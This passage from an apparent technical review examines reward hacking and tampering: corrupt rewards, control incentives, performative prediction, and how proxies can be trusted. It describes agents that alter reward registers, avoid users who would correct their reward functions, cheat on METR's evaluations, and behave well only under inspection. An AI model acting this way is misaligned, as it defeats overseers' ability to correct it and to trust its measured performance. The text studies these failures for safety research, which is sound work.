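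Limiting the number of corrupt states still doesn't prevent high regret. Theorem 16 describes environments where the agent can reach any state and stay there, and where good states are plentiful. With 100 risky states, two of them corrupt, an agent that maximises observed reward can have a regret of 0.99 per step. A Bayesian agent that treats observed rewards only as evidence about the true ones can have the same regret. It eventually settles on the state that looks best given its beliefs, but that state is the worst one in some world with exactly the same observations.

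### Cross-checks and random choice

One solution is to let the agent learn a state's reward while it is in a different state. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent observes the shower's reward only while standing in the shower, so it never gets a reading that conflicts with the faulty sensor's. A robot in the kitchen could instead ask a person what standing in the shower is worth. Everitt and colleagues call this decoupled feedback. They prove that if at most q states are corrupt, an agent can learn every true reward as long as it can observe each state's reward either from a safe state or from more than 2q states. If at most one state is corrupt, three states are enough, because at least two of them will show the true reward.

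This works when corruption depends on where the agent is rather than what it asks about, which is plausible for a faulty sensor. The vote can't correct an error that every supervisor makes, such as overrating films.

The other approach is quantilisation, in which the agent picks at random among all states whose observed reward is at least δ, instead of choosing the state with the highest. Suppose 0.1% of states are corrupt and good states are common enough that at least a fraction 1 − δ of all states reach the threshold. With δ = 0.968, at least 3.2% of states qualify, so at most about 3.2% of the agent's picks are corrupt. Its average true reward is then at least 0.968 × 0.968 = 0.94.

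Everitt and colleagues tested this on a grid of 25 squares. One square gave an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0, and between one and four goal squares gave an observed and true reward of 0.9. A standard learning method that maximises observed reward spent nearly all its time on the corrupt square and averaged a true reward of at most 0.03. With four goal squares, the quantilising agents averaged between 0.67 and 0.77, depending on δ. Random choice offers little protection when good options are as rare as corrupt ones. With one goal square, the quantilising agents averaged between 0.05 and 0.38, less than the 0.45 that an even choice between the goal and the corrupt square would give.

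The corrupt reward process doesn't treat interference with the measure as a separate kind of failure. Its corruption function, C, is a fixed function of the state, so it covers the altered register only if the state includes the alteration. Everitt and colleagues leave corruption that changes with the agent's actions to future work.

### Does the teacher have a reason to control the register?

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, ask instead whether an agent would gain from controlling a particular variable. They draw the situation as a causal influence diagram, with one node each for the agent's decision, its utility (the quantity it maximises) and every other relevant variable. An arrow from one variable to another means that the first can influence the second. An arrow into the decision shows what the agent knows when it decides.

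A two-week version of the register problem contains two chains of arrows:

teacher's decision → class's understanding → marks

teacher's decision → register → marks

In the first week, the teacher either teaches or alters the register. In the second week, an honest register gives 3 marks if she taught and 0 if she didn't, while an altered one gives 5 either way. She maximises marks, so she alters the register.

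An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if changing X alone, to the value that another decision d would have given it, would change the agent's expected utility. In symbols, every optimal policy satisfies

E[U with X set to X(d)] ≠ E[U].

(The printed definition doesn't say how to choose d. The natural reading is that some d has to make a difference.)

If the register is restored to the condition in which teaching would have left it, but the class remains untaught, marks fall from 5 to 0. The teacher therefore has an incentive to control the register. If the register stays altered and the class instead gains what it would have learned from teaching, marks stay at 5, so she has no incentive to control what the class understands.

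An agent can have a control incentive on a measure without having a reason to corrupt it. If an altered register gave only 1 mark, the teacher would teach and get 3. She would still have a control incentive on the register, because altering it would lower her marks, but only an incentive to keep it as it is.

Theorem 18 makes it possible to check a diagram for incentives without knowing the numbers. The diagram allows a control incentive on a variable exactly when a chain of arrows leads from the decision through that variable to utility. If there is no such chain, the incentive is absent whatever the numbers are. A chain shows only that some choice of numbers would create the incentive, and the actual numbers may not.

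### Breaking the chain

Designers can use this result to remove an incentive. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) examines agents that judge future states by their current reward function. Such a teacher would judge the second week by the honest register of the first. The chain through the second week's register disappears, so altering that register is worth 0 to her, while teaching is worth 3.

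In longer tasks an agent can still have a reason to influence its reward function, because future versions of that function will affect what it does. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a gridworld where the designers want diamonds but the initial reward function rewards rocks. A user corrects the reward function if the agent passes by, and the agent can also change the settings itself. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent makes the rewards for rocks and diamonds both positive and collects everything. An agent that uses its current reward function, but foresees how a correction would change its later behaviour, avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. An agent that plans as if its current reward function would always guide it has no reason to avoid the user, so the user corrects the function and the agent gathers diamonds. The second agent interferes with the measure by keeping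 a wrong one in place, even though it falsifies nothing.

Everitt, Carey and colleagues suggest a similar fix for a system that recommends posts. If clicks are its reward, the system may have an incentive to change users' opinions so that they click more. The designers could instead reward it for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the users' original opinions. The fix works only if that model isn't influenced by the effects of posts that users have already read.

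### What the incentive criterion rules out and what it ignores

If the diagram is correct and no chain runs through the measure, the criterion rules out metric manipulation as a strategy, even for a very capable agent. It therefore covers the unrecorded alteration that unhackability, the angle and the correlation don't cover. It doesn't rule out accidents, where a policy changes a variable as a side effect of something else.

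The criterion does not cover noise or extremal errors. If nobody can control the register but films earn 4 marks and explaining earns 3, the teacher still shows films all year. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues say that their methods leave open how to specify a good reward.

The criterion has a less obvious gap when the agent intervenes on a shared cause. The reading programme creates a chain from the decision through reading ability to marks, so the diagram allows a control incentive on reading ability, just as it does on the register. This holds whether or not better reading also improves understanding, because the agent's utility contains only marks. The criterion therefore can't distinguish a helpful intervention from a harmful one, and it doesn't depend on whether marks and understanding remain correlated afterwards.

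The designer has to decide which variables the agent may control. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues point out that an ordinary Markov decision process can't show whether an agent has tampered with its reward function, because the answer depends on which part of the environment counts as the reward function and on what its users assumed. The designer also has to know the causal structure. If the designer overlooks the teacher's access to the register and leaves out that arrow, the diagram will show no incentive. When several incentives exist, the diagram doesn't show which is strongest.

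*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) defines when an agent intends an outcome, and finds that intention has the same graphical criteria as control incentives. If no causal chain runs from the agent's decision through the measure to its utility, this also rules out deliberate tampering, though the presence of a chain doesn't show that the agent intends anything.

### Could a reward forbid all tampering?

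Skalse and colleagues call the line between gaming and tampering imprecise because, they say, a reward could forbid all tampering if the state captured the tampering's effects. Suppose the state does record alterations, and the authority adds a rule that deducts 100 marks for every week with an altered register. The register itself applies this rule, so a teacher who can rewrite the register can also delete the rule and collect 5 marks a week as before. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues make the general point that a reward function can't punish an agent once another function has replaced it.

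A fine can work if the teacher incurs it before the alteration takes effect. In the longer version of the example, she could earn 45 marks by altering the register and at most 30 honestly, so a fine of more than 15 marks in the week of the break-in would deter her. This assumes that the altered register gives her at most 5 marks a week. If she can enter any number, no fixed fine is large enough.

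The remark holds up better when the agent leaves the reward function intact and falsifies the function's input, for example by sticking a picture of a diamond on a camera. Suppose a deterministic policy reliably does the task. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues observe that a reward function based on the whole history of actions and observations could then give reward only while the agent does exactly what that policy would do. They acknowledge that such a function is not much use, since it would usually be easier to program the policy directly.

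Skalse and colleagues are therefore right about the true reward, which nobody can edit and which can assign tampering any value the designers like, but they are not right in general about the program that computes the proxy reward. Even with the register included in the state, the designers can't remove the reversed pair by choosing a better proxy, because the teacher decides the proxy reward in every altered state.

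### A correct reward and a false reading

Interference can do harm even when the reward is exactly right. Ashton (2020), in *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's law and Reinforcement Learning*, describes a dog deciding whether to wear a coat on a walk. High air pressure usually brings sunshine, and a barometer shows the pressure correctly 90% of the time. The dog can leave with or without its coat, wait, or press a button that sets the barometer to "high". The reward is 8 for walking in the sun without a coat, 4 for walking in the rain with one, and −8 for wearing a coat in the sun or going without one in the rain. Waiting or pressing the button gives a reward of −1.

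If the reading is high and the dog has not pressed the button, the chance of sun is 82%, so leaving without a coat is worth 0.82 × 8 − 0.18 × 8 = 5.12 on average. If the dog has pressed the button, the reading carries no information, so the chance of sun is 50% and leaving without a coat is worth 0 on average.

Ashton trained two standard algorithms ten times each, with the true pressure hidden. DQN, which learns from stored past steps, pressed the button in all ten runs and averaged a reward of 2.05. A2C, which learns only from steps taken under its current policy, waited for a genuine high reading every time and averaged 4.15. When one period's pressure helped to predict the next, DQN again learned to press the button in all ten runs. Ashton tentatively suggests that because DQN's memory doesn't record the previous action, it mixes genuine high readings with false ones and assigns both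 the same average result.

Ashton classes this as metric manipulation, one of Manheim and Garrabrant's causal effects. The criteria that compare a proxy with a true reward can't detect it, because here the two are identical. The incentive criterion doesn't detect it either. The reading affects the dog's reward only through the dog's own later decision, and Everitt, Hutter and colleagues explain that the only incentive to influence a reading in that situation is to make it more informative. Pressing the button makes it less informative, so an optimal agent has no reason to press it. DQN pressed it because it had learned to interpret the reading wrongly, and a criterion about optimal policies doesn't cover such errors. A criterion based on results could still count the case as hacking. If the base policy waits for an honest high reading, the trained dog does worse than the base policy, which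 meets Laidlaw and colleagues' threshold for hacking.

### Tomatoes that only look watered

A statistical criterion can sometimes prevent interference with the measure without a causal model. In Laidlaw and colleagues' gridworld, a robot should keep tomatoes watered, but the proxy rewards tomatoes that look watered, and they all look watered when the robot stands in the sprinkler. The base policy had a true return of 5.86. Training on the proxy alone lowered it to 2.35, while training with a chi-squared penalty on state-action occupancies raised it to 9.17.

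The sprinkler breaks the link between appearance and water, so this is a causal failure. The penalty prevents this failure only because standing in the sprinkler is unusual under the base policy.

The method would fail if the interference were brief and left no trace in the state. Suppose the robot could tint its camera lens in a single step, making every tomato look watered from then on. With γ = 0.99, one step at the start is 1% of discounted time. If the base policy spends 0.1% of its time on that step, and the robot otherwise behaves as before, the divergence is less than 0.1. With a correlation of 0.8 and a proxy gain of 1.8 standard deviations, Laidlaw and colleagues' bound would then guarantee a true gain of about 2 standard deviations, although the robot waters no more tomatoes than before. The penalty would still limit the damage, because once every tomato looks watered, the robot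 has nothing to gain by moving further from the base policy. But the guarantee would be false, because it holds only if the proxy depends solely on the recorded state and action.

### How capable is a model that cheats on the test?

Evaluators face a related problem when they measure what a model can do. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard set-up, and its estimate depended on how it scored the attempts that involved cheating.

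| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. The first may be too low, because the model might have solved some of those tasks without cheating, or too high, because undetected cheating still counts as success. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several informative long tasks, which explains the very wide interval. The last figure uses the observed score without correction. The formal definitions take the true reward as given, but here an evaluator has to choose one, and the choice changes the estimate by a factor of more than 20.

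METR believed, based on other evidence, that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. This evidence was the benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Relying on other sources resembles decoupled feedback and shares its weakness, since it helps only if the same corruption doesn't affect those sources.

Detection is a measure that a model could interfere with. METR found it reassuring that the misbehaviour was fairly overt and that OpenAI had caught and reported it. METR says it could become more concerned if future models appear to misbehave much less, because they may have learned to evade detection.

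## Which definitions hold when other agents respond to the measure?

Agents other than trained models also react to a measure. Once a school authority announces that it will judge by marks, publishers bring out books that match the test and families pay for coaching. Manheim and Garrabrant classify these reactions as adversarial effects.

### An environment that depends on the proxy

Unhackability, the angle and the correlation all compare two rewards in one environment, so none of them can represent other agents' responses to the measure. Those responses change how likely each next state is. The true return of a policy π is still the sum of R(s, a) η(s, a), but the occupancies η then depend on the proxy reward R̃ as well as on π.

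Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, study a closely related problem, in which the rewards and transitions respond to the policy that a learner deploys. One of their examples has a single state and two actions, a and b. If the policy chooses a with probability θ, then a pays 1/2 − εθ and b pays 1/2 + εθ, as if an exam board set fewer questions of whatever kind teachers drilled. The average reward is

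θ(1/2 − εθ) + (1 − θ)(1/2 + εθ) = 1/2 + εθ(1 − 2θ).

With ε = 0.2, always choosing b gives a return of 0.5 and always choosing a gives 0.3, but choosing a a quarter of the time gives 0.525. In a fixed environment with one state, mixing two actions can never give a higher return than the better of the two, because return is linear in occupancy. The proof that almost every proxy is hackable and the stopping rule based on the angle both rely on that linearity, so neither applies when other agents respond.

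### Buying marks

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models the response as a game between a Jury and a Contestant. The Jury publishes a rule that accepts or rejects people by their features. The Contestant, who sees the rule, can change those features at a known cost. Acceptance is worth 1 and rejection −1, so a rejected person makes a change only if it secures acceptance at a cost below 2. The Jury wants its decisions to match what people deserved before they changed anything. For example, a school might select pupils by the number of books in their parents' home because that number correlates with success at school. Parents who know the rule can raise the number by filling an attic with unread books.

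Suppose applicants for an advanced course have levels of understanding spread evenly from 0 to 100, and the authority wants to admit everyone with at least 60. Without coaching, marks equal understanding, so the angle between the two rewards is zero, their correlation is 1, and a pass mark of 60 admits exactly the right applicants. But coaching raises marks without raising understanding, at a cost of 0.1 per mark, and applicants will use it to gain up to 20 marks if that gets them in. Once the authority announces the pass mark, every applicant with an understanding between 40 and 60 gets enough coaching to reach it, and a third of those admitted have an understanding below 60.

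The authority can anticipate this by setting the pass mark at 80. Pupils with an understanding above 60 can then afford to reach it and weaker pupils can't, so the course gets the right pupils again. But pupils between 60 and 80 still pay an average of 1 each for coaching to get places they deserved anyway.

This solution works because everyone faces the same cost per mark. Suppose half the families pay only 0.05 per mark, so they can buy up to 40 marks. Every pass mark from 80 to 100 then gives the wrong result for 10% of applicants, and lower pass marks give more wrong results. At 80 the errors are weak pupils who get in with cheap coaching, and at 100 they are good pupils who stay out because their coaching is expensive.

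Hardt and colleagues give efficient methods for finding a nearly optimal rule when costs are separable, meaning the cost of a change is a number that depends only on the new position minus a number that depends only on the old one. The cost of books has this form. For general costs, finding a nearly optimal rule is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP. In tests on spam from a Brazilian social network, their method beat a standard classifier even when there was little gaming and their estimate of the spammers' costs was inaccurate.

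Their model assumes that the changes agents make never improve the quality being measured. If coaching taught pupils some mathematics, the authority might be glad to have the extra pupils, but the model would still count them as mistakes.

### Retraining until nothing changes

An authority that doesn't know what coaching costs could start somewhere, see how the admitted and rejected pupils turn out, and adjust its pass mark. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, analyse this kind of retraining. They write D(θ) for the data that appear after someone deploys a model with parameters θ. In the school example, θ is the pass mark. A model is *performatively stable* if no other model has a lower loss on the data that the deployed model itself produces:

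loss(θ, D(θ)) ≤ loss(θ′, D(θ)) for every θ′.

It is *performatively optimal* if no other model would have a lower loss on the data that the other model would produce:

loss(θ, D(θ)) ≤ loss(θ′, D(θ′)) for every θ′.

Strategic classification is a special case, and the Jury's best rule is the optimal one.

Suppose the authority starts at 60 and can choose any whole mark. The pupils who bought their way in all score exactly 60 and are all too weak, so a pass mark of 61 would have been better. Next year the buyers score exactly 61, and the authority moves to 62. By the time it reaches 70, the buyers are pupils with an understanding between 50 and 70, and half of them deserve their places. Raising the pass mark to 71 would now exclude more good pupils than weak ones, so the authority stops. The rule is now stable but wrongly admits 10% of applicants, although there would be no mistakes with a pass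 mark of 80.

The data can't show the authority its error. Among pupils who prepared for a pass mark of 70, a pass mark of 80 would have misjudged 20%, twice as many as the current rule. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) puts the idea well: the data that a stable predictor induces can't refute its optimality. (Pass marks from 51 to 69 fit the same data equally well, because nobody scores in that range, so the authority also has to resist lowering the mark.)

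Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a unique stable model if

Lβ/α < 1.

Here L limits how far the data move when the parameters change by one unit, β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change, and α is the minimum upward curvature of the loss. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most Lβ/α. The theorem doesn't cover the pass mark, because the number of mistakes changes in jumps, not smoothly.

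When the response is abrupt, a stable model may not exist. In one of their examples, an event happens exactly when the forecast puts its probability below one half, like a traffic jam that drivers avoid once they hear about it. A forecaster who retrains on the latest outcome alternates between 0 and 1 forever. In *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) prove that when the response is slightly stronger than the theorem allows (Lβ/α just above 1), finding an approximately stable model is in general as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a game, for which nobody knows an efficient method.

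Under suitable conditions on the loss, stable and optimal models are close if the response is weak. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) stress in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that the two models can otherwise be far apart, and develop methods that aim for the optimum directly.

An optimal model isn't necessarily desirable, however. Suppose a school forecasts that 50% + θ of its upper stream and 50% − θ of its lower stream will pass. Without any forecast, the pass rates would be 60% and 40%, but teachers encourage the pupils they expect to do well, which raises the upper rate by θ/5 and lowers the lower rate by the same amount. (This adapts a coin-tossing example in Perdomo and colleagues.) Retraining gives the upper stream forecasts of 60%, 62%, 62.4% and so on, approaching an accurate 62.5%. But the forecast with the lowest average squared error is about 66.7%, even though only 63.3% would then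 pass. Exaggerating the gap between the streams widens the real gap, which makes individual results easier to predict, but a school that wants pupils to learn has no reason to want a wider gap.

Performative prediction accounts for other people's responses to a model, but it has only one loss, so it does not distinguish between proxy and true reward. An optimal model is by definition the best available one after everyone has responded, provided the loss measures the true goal. If the loss is a proxy, a stable or even optimal model can still produce a bad result.

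Reinforcement learning makes stability harder to reach. Mandal and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the learner's objective subtracts a large enough penalty, λ/2 times the sum of the learner's squared occupancies. But with one state, γ = 0.9 and rewards that change by at most 0.01 per unit of occupancy, the theorem requires λ to exceed 2,400. A learner with two actions and rewards between 0 and 1 would then choose both actions almost equally often, whatever their rewards.

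Randomising between models is an alternative. In the traffic example, a forecaster who alternates at random between exactly one half and just below it gets an average loss that no single forecast could noticeably improve on. Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, explains that such mixtures remove the need to limit the response in performative prediction, but shows that they aren't enough in reinforcement learning when transitions also respond. A random mixture of policies can always become *locally* stable, which means roughly that no change looks worthwhile when states are weighted by how often the deployed policies visit them. Another policy might still do much better by reaching states that the deployed policies rarely visit.

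### Correcting for a response of known cost

Charles Goodhart first stated his law almost fifty years before he co-wrote *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023). The paper considers a statistician who has clean historical data and publishes a formula for predicting outcomes from people's features. Once people know the formula, they manipulate their features to raise their predictions.

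Suppose a formula uses one feature with slope b, and shifting that feature by an amount a costs (c/2) × a². Each extra unit raises the prediction by b and costs c × a, so people stop at a = b/c. Their predictions are too high by b²/c. With b = 0.8 and c = 0.1, everyone shifts the feature by 8 units, and the formula overestimates everyone by 6.4. The statistician can remove the bias by subtracting 6.4 from every prediction.

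The manipulation continues because each person still gains 0.8 from an extra unit. Everyone still gives up 3.2 to produce a shift that the formula has already discounted. Hennessy and Goodhart point out that smaller slopes would reduce this waste, but a statistician who cares only about accuracy has too little reason to choose them.

If the cost depends on the percentage by which people inflate a feature, the slope has to change instead. For an old slope of 0.75 and c = 1, the new slope b must satisfy b + b² = 0.75, so b = 0.5. People then inflate the feature by half, which makes the slope relative to the uninflated feature 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75, as before.

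Both corrections follow from a general procedure. For each candidate formula, the statistician alters the historical data as people would have altered their features in response to that formula, then chooses the formula that does best on the altered data. With this procedure, the school authority would have chosen a pass mark of 80 at the outset. The statistician must know the costs of altering features and assume that the relationship between the true features and the outcome stays the same. The procedure therefore corrects for one adversarial effect, but not for any extremal or causal change in that relationship.

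### An agent that neglects what nobody measures

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, adapt a result from economics. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that people with several tasks shift their effort towards the ones that are easy to measure. In Wang and Huang's version, a designer cares about N aspects of quality but evaluates only K of them. The agent has a limited budget of effort, with diminishing returns on each aspect. It behaves as if it gave each aspect the weight

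- λr + (1 − λ)w if the designer evaluates it,
- (1 − λ)w if not,

where w is the designer's own weight and r is the weight in the evaluation. λ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far the evaluation, as opposed to the designer's real goals, drives the agent.

Their Proposition 1 states that the agent never puts more effort into an unevaluated aspect than the designer would want, that it puts in strictly less when every aspect gets some effort, and that total quality suffers. The proof divides the agent's weight for each aspect by the designer's. This ratio is 1 − λ for unevaluated aspects and higher for all evaluated ones, so the agent shifts its fixed budget of effort towards the evaluated ones.

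For example, a teacher has 10 hours to divide between calculation, which the test covers, and proof, which it doesn't. All weights are 1, λ is one half, and e hours on either subject produce √e in quality. She acts as if calculation were worth 1 and proof 0.5, so she spends 8 hours on calculation and 2 on proof. This gives a total quality of 4.24, compared with 4.47 for the designer's preferred split of 5 hours each.

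Wang and Huang present reward hacking as an unavoidable consequence of axioms that nobody could reasonably deny, one of which is that an evaluation has fewer dimensions than quality. But their result also depends heavily on the weights they assume. If an evaluation produces a single score equal to the designer's weighted sum of all N aspects of quality, an agent that maximises it does exactly what the designer wants, even though the score has only one dimension. Agents neglect aspects that the score leaves out, and a score with few dimensions can still include every aspect.

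They also claim too much in one corollary. They conclude that, if effort is equally productive everywhere, any aspect the evaluation overvalues gets more effort than the designer would want. In a counterexample, three aspects each have a true weight of 1, but the evaluation weights them at 1.1, 5 and 0. With λ = 0.5 and the teacher's square-root returns, the first aspect gets about 11% of the effort instead of a third, because the second draws effort away from it.

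Proposition 2 concerns agents with tools, where the number of aspects grows with the square of the number of tools if many pairs of tools interact. Ten tools that all interact in pairs have at least 55 aspects, and a hundred have at least 5,050. A designer who can check five aspects per tool covers at most 91% of the 55 and 10% of the 5,050. This fall in coverage follows from the assumptions, but the further claim that the harm keeps growing doesn't. Proposition 1 doesn't establish that lower coverage means more harm, and the unchecked interactions might matter very little.

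The evaluation stays fixed in both propositions, so the "equilibrium" is one agent's best division of effort. This resembles Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot, whose objective omits some attributes. Wang and Huang also consider an agent that makes its work harder to assess. They conjecture, but say they haven't proved, that this starts to benefit the agent above some level of capability.

### Three kinds of adversary

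"Adversarial" can refer to a trained agent that maximises the proxy, to outsiders who game it, or to a trained agent that has its own goals and behaves differently under evaluation. A definition that holds for one of these can fail for another.

An agent that only maximises the proxy exploits the measure without opposing anyone. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in evaluating language models, notes that a finite evaluation can explain neglect even when no agent is malicious. It also cites a comparison in which DeepSeek-V3 exploited flaws in a tool-use benchmark 0.6% of the time, while a sibling model tuned by reinforcement learning did so 13.9% of the time. The comparison covers only one family of models, and the survey calls the evidence suggestive.

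Unhackability, the correlation bound and a valid bound on the angle don't depend on the agent's aims, so all three hold against this adversary as long as the model of the task includes everything the agent can do. The incentive criterion also holds, because it assumes an agent that maximises a known utility.

**Outsiders who game the proxy.** A guarantee for a fixed environment holds only until outsiders, such as coached pupils or publishers, respond to the measure. In the pass-mark example, an authority that measured the correlation before its announcement would find r = 1, and Laidlaw and colleagues' formula would then set the penalty at zero. The incentive criterion doesn't help either, because it describes what the trained agent gains from controlling a variable and doesn't constrain anyone else.

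Models that include the response do better, but each needs something that the authority may not have. To use Hardt and colleagues' rule or Hennessy and Goodhart's corrections, the authority must know the costs of manipulation. Performative optimality needs a loss that measures the true goal and a way to learn how people would respond to untried rules. Stability needs less information but gives less protection, as the pass mark of 70 shows.

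**An agent that behaves differently under evaluation.** Suppose the authority records marks every week but can judge understanding only in the half of the weeks when an inspector is present. Explaining earns 3 marks and is worth 3 in understanding, problems earn 2 and are worth 2, and films earn 4 and are worth 0. The teacher divides her time equally between explaining and problems during inspections, and shows films in all other weeks. The correlation between marks and understanding is 1 in the inspected weeks but −0.75 over the whole year.

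More inspections of the same kind wouldn't catch a teacher who shows films only when the inspector is away. If she showed them in a random 1% of weeks instead, 500 inspections would have a better than 99% chance of catching at least one showing. An attentive authority might notice that marks of 4 never occur during inspections, but a teacher who wanted to hide the films could avoid that pattern too.

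The theorems remain true, but the developer can no longer rely on the numbers that go into them. In the correlation bound, if the base policy is a trusted human's behaviour, r may be correct and only χ² wrong. If the base policy is an earlier version of the same model, both may be wrong. The angle is more robust in one respect, because experts who judged a complete list of activities would still find the correct 131°. But experts who judged only the activities they observed would see no difference between the rewards.

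Unhackability doesn't require estimating such a quantity, but it gives little protection here. A neglected class may earn fewer marks, but this reveals the neglect only if someone counts the marks when the teacher thinks nobody is looking. The incentive criterion can fail outright, because a diagram that treats marks as the teacher's utility doesn't show what she would do to pursue another goal.

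Wang and Huang suggest estimating λ by comparing an agent's behaviour with and without evaluation. This would reveal the teacher's films if the authority could observe her without her knowing. If she recognises the observation as another inspection, she will behave the same way in both samples, and the authority may conclude that she doesn't need watching. METR is concerned about the same problem in models that learn to evade detection.

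## How do the criteria judge one example, and what does each permit?

Suppose a language model gives one answer to a question, and there are four possible kinds of answer. A is useless, B is half right, C is right, and D is a fluent fabrication that leaves the reader worse off than no answer would. The reward model scores A, B and C correctly but badly overrates D.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
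| Base policy | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1% |
| True reward | 0 | 1 | 2 | −2 |
| Proxy reward | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

Because the example has only one step, a policy's occupancies are the probabilities it gives to the four answers, and its return is its average reward. The base policy has a true return of 0.97 and a proxy return of 1.03. The policy that maximises the proxy always gives D, so its true return is −2. No published source seems to work through this case, so the verdicts below are calculations from the definitions.

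### One proxy, several verdicts

On the three fixed policies "always A", "always B" and "always C", the proxy is unhackable because the two rewards are identical for these policies. Adding "always D" makes the proxy hackable, because that policy has the highest proxy return and the lowest true return, so it forms a reversed pair with each of the others. Switching from "always C" to "always D" lowers the true return by 4, the whole range of true returns, so no useful tolerance for small losses would permit this proxy.

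Under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, D is weighted only by how often the base policy uses it. Both rewards have a variance of 0.749 under the base policy, and their covariance is 1.57 − 0.97 × 1.03 = 0.571. The correlation is therefore 0.571/0.749 = 0.76, so the proxy is reasonably good. It is still hackable by this definition, because the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the base policy's 0.97.

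The proxy does much worse when judged by the projected angle. Subtracting each reward's plain average leaves (−0.25, 0.75, 1.75, −2.25) for the true reward and (−1.75, −0.75, 0.25, 2.25) for the proxy. Their dot product is −4.75 and both have a squared length of 8.75, so the cosine is −0.54. That makes the angle 123°, which means the proxy points away from the true reward.

The two measures disagree only because of their weights. In a one-step problem, the cosine of the projected angle is itself a correlation, the one that results from giving every answer the same weight. D then counts for 25% instead of 1%. If the base policy gave D with probability p and split the rest equally between A, B and C, the covariance would be

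2/3 − (29/3)p + 9p²,

which reaches zero at p = 2/27, or 7.4%. A base policy that fabricated more often than that, up to the 25% of equal weights and well beyond, would make the correlation negative, and the reward model would no longer qualify as a proxy at all.

The correlation can give D's error less than full weight because the bound that goes with it also includes the chi-squared divergence, which is 99 for "always D" and only 1/0.33 − 1 = 2.03 for "always C". The angle has no accompanying divergence term, so it has to count D's error in full.

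Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, constructs a similar example with five outputs and two faulty proxies. One proxy overrates two rare outputs, and the other overrates the output that the base policy produces half the time. With the rare fault, best-of-n sampling raises the true reward from 0.31 to about 0.68 and then lowers it towards 0.10. With the common fault, the true reward falls from the start. Wahi doesn't calculate correlations, but the numbers given imply 0.93 for the proxy with the rare fault and −0.43 for the other. Only the proxy with the rare fault would therefore meet the correlation criterion.

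### What the bound says about C and D

For "always C", the proxy gain is 0.97, or 1.12 standard deviations. With r = 0.76, Laidlaw and colleagues' theorem guarantees a true gain of at least

(1.12 − 0.647 × √2.03)/0.762 = 0.26 standard deviations,

which is 0.23 in the original units. The actual gain is 1.03. For "always D", the same formula gives −3.42, which is no assurance of anything.

The sharper bound in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* is 0.25 for C and −2.97 for D. The bound for D exactly matches the loss from "always D" because the true reward differs from the proxy only on D, which makes it the worst reward for this policy that the correlation allows.

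A developer wouldn't need to know r precisely here. The bound is positive for C if r exceeds 0.62, and for D only if r exceeds 0.94. Any estimate between those values leads to the right decision about both policies.

### A proxy with nothing wrong but noise

Now suppose there is no D, the base policy gives A, B and C equally often, and the reward model scores them 0.3, 0.8 and 1.7 instead of 0, 1 and 2. The reward model still ranks the three answers correctly.

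This pair is hackable if policies can mix answers. A model that gives C 40% of the time and A otherwise has a higher proxy return than "always B" (0.86 against 0.8) but a lower true return (0.8 against 1). The worst such reversal is from "always B" to a mixture of A and just over 35.7% C, which has a slightly higher proxy return and a true return of about 0.71, so the loss in true return is at most 0.29. However, "always C" maximises both the proxy and the true return.

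| | Four answers | Noise only |
|---|---|---|
| Unhackable on the fixed policies | no, because of D | yes |
| Unhackable on all mixtures | no | no |
| Largest loss in a reversed pair | 4 | 0.29 |
| Correlation under the base policy | 0.76 | 0.99 |
| Projected angle | 123° | 9° |
| True return, base policy | 0.97 | 1 |
| True return, proxy's best policy | −2 | 2 |
| Guaranteed gain from "always C" (actual gain) | 0.23 (1.03) | 0.90 (1) |

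Unhackability on all mixtures is the only criterion in the table that fails to separate the two cases.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* describes Laidlaw and colleagues' definition as less strict than Skalse and colleagues'. The noise-only case fits that description, but some cases don't. Suppose a teacher gets a strong or a weak class at random each week, and marks, the proxy, depend only on the class: 3 for strong and 1 for weak. Understanding, the true reward, equals the marks if she explains and is zero if she shows films. With a base teacher who always explains, the proxy and the true reward are perfectly correlated. No way of teaching changes the marks, so the proxy is trivial and therefore unhackable under Skalse and colleagues' definition. But this also makes every policy optimal for the proxy, including showing films all year, which produces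 far less understanding than the base teacher does. Under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition the proxy is hackable, which seems right.

### Optimising without limit

Unhackability over all policies gives a developer the most freedom, because any training method that only moves to policies with higher proxy return is safe, however long it runs.

To use this permission, the developer has to know how the true reward ranks every policy, including policies that rely on answers nobody has seen. In the four-answer example, the developer has to know that D exists and is bad. Someone who knew all this could write down a reward equivalent to the true one, which by Skalse and colleagues' theorem is the only kind of informative proxy that passes.

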